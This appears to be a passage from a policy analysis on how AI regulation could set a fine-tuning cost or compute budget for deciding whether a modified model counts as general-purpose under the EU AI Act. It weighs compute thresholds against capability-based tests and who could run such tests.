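Several legal texts imply a budget for modifying a model but don't state it, so a court would have to guess how large it is. Executive Order 14110 covered models that someone could "easily" modify to be dangerous, and the EU's 2026 ban on systems that make sexual images without consent refers to results that require no "significant technical modification". The Code of Practice comes closer to setting a figure. A provider that tests its model against an imagined criminal group with $50,000 has in effect set B at $50,000, but only for particular dangers and only for models with systemic risk.

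Williams and colleagues list compute-equivalent gain as a possible trigger, though they consider it difficult to measure and interpret. It is closely related to a test based on how few resources a modification required, but it measures how much the finished modification achieved.

Researchers have defined something similar for technical purposes. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) bases its definition on whether fine-tuning can adapt a capability of the original model to a new task, using a dataset much smaller than the pretraining data. The definition uses the symbol ≪ for "much smaller", which is sufficient in mathematics, but a law would have to replace it with a number.

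### How large should the budget be?

A budget of $1,000 would count the mathematical reasoning that s1 added for a few tens of dollars, but not the programming that the Weibo team added to Qwen's maths model for $7,800. A budget of $10,000 would count both. No technical fact makes either figure right, so a regulator would have to decide whose efforts the law should anticipate, such as those of a hobbyist, a small company or a well-funded criminal group.

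If the budget is too large, every model counts as general. At the Weibo team's price, $1 million buys roughly 9×10^23 FLOP. Training the general model behind Qwen's maths model took about 1.66×10^23 FLOP, which would cost around $185,000 at that price. A million-dollar budget would therefore be enough to train a network with random weights into a model that the Commission would presume to be general-purpose, so the untrained network would pass the test even though it can do nothing.

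Comparing the model with a blank network, one with random weights, would solve this problem. The regulator would count an ability only if training the model to have it takes much less compute than training a blank network to have it, say a tenth as much or less. A weather model would then not count as able to write essays, because starting from its weights would save almost no compute. Qwen's maths model would count as able to program, because the Weibo run used about 4% of the compute used to train the general model, and a blank network would probably have needed at least that model's training first.

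Progress in chips and training methods is harder to deal with. A budget in dollars buys more training each year as chips improve. A budget in FLOP does not depend on prices, but it also achieves more as people find methods that need less compute. The law would have to choose a date for judging what the budget can achieve, as with the word "easily" in the US order. Judging each model by the methods available at its release would be fair to the provider, but it would ignore abilities that become reachable later.

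Better teacher models, like the one behind the second version of s1, make the choice more important and raise the question of how to count the teacher. Counting the teacher's own training would put nearly all distilled abilities over the budget, while counting nothing for the teacher would leave out most of the work. A sensible middle course would be to count what the fine-tuner has to pay, which is the market price of the teacher's answers, or nothing if someone has already published them. The result would depend on what other companies sell and publish, which the provider of the original model does not control.

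### Who could run a budget test?

The cost in the definition is a minimum, which nobody can measure directly. An evaluator who succeeds for $5,000 has shown that the cost is at most $5,000, but a failure proves much less. Providers who want their models to stay outside the law would have little reason to look for better recipes.

A full test would also be expensive. With 20 tasks, five attempts per task and a budget of $10,000 per attempt, the training alone could cost $1 million. The AI Office could afford this for a few important models, and large developers could afford it for their own, but a small firm with one specialist model could not. The test would cost far more than most of the modifications it is meant to anticipate.

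Outsiders could do some of the testing for open-weight models. The law could presume that a specialist model is narrow until someone publishes a fine-tuning recipe, its cost and the resulting scores, and a regulator reproduces the result. The Weibo team's paper is roughly the kind of evidence this would need. The presumption would end only after people could already use the ability, so this rule would suit duties such as documentation better than precautions against serious harm.

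### What compute still does better

None of these tests can be applied as early as a compute threshold. Developers plan their training runs and allocate the compute in advance, according to recital 112 of the Act. The European Commission relies on this recital in expecting providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins, and providers may have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before training ends. Compute is also easy to check. A Commission spokesperson called the criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward, according to The Stack.

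Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), a group of compliance professionals, point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that a modifier may be unable to estimate the relevant compute without information from the original provider. They describe a cautious approach, in which a company documents every adaptation in case it counts, and a more pragmatic one, in which a company accepts a provider's duties only if it crosses the compute threshold or has clearly altered the model's behaviour, generality or risks. The pragmatic approach already includes an informal test of behavioural change, with each company deciding what "clearly" means.

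Researchers disagree on how much weight compute deserves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and some would use them only alongside measures closer to the actual risk. According to the paper, training compute is easy to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk, while usage data could reflect a model's risk well but may be hard to obtain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone. It notes that different types of model need very different amounts, that better algorithms quickly make thresholds outdated, and that compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. It considers thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but not yet practical enough.

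There is still a good case for using compute to decide whom to examine first, as *Beyond Training* (2026) also concludes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. That would help with general progress, but no single threshold can distinguish between two models that were trained with the same compute but differ in the abilities they can gain with a little fine-tuning.

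A regulator could improve the first screening without testing, by asking providers and modifiers a few factual questions they can already answer. One is whether the model learned from a stronger one. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from a general-purpose model is itself general unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the developer knows which teacher model it used. Another is whether a specialist model began as a general one, since narrowing often leaves much of the original breadth in place. The regulator could also ask what the pretraining data contained, since its contents seem to strongly affect the results of fine-tuning. It could then reserve ability profiles and budget tests for models whose answers suggest that a little training would greatly extend their abilities.
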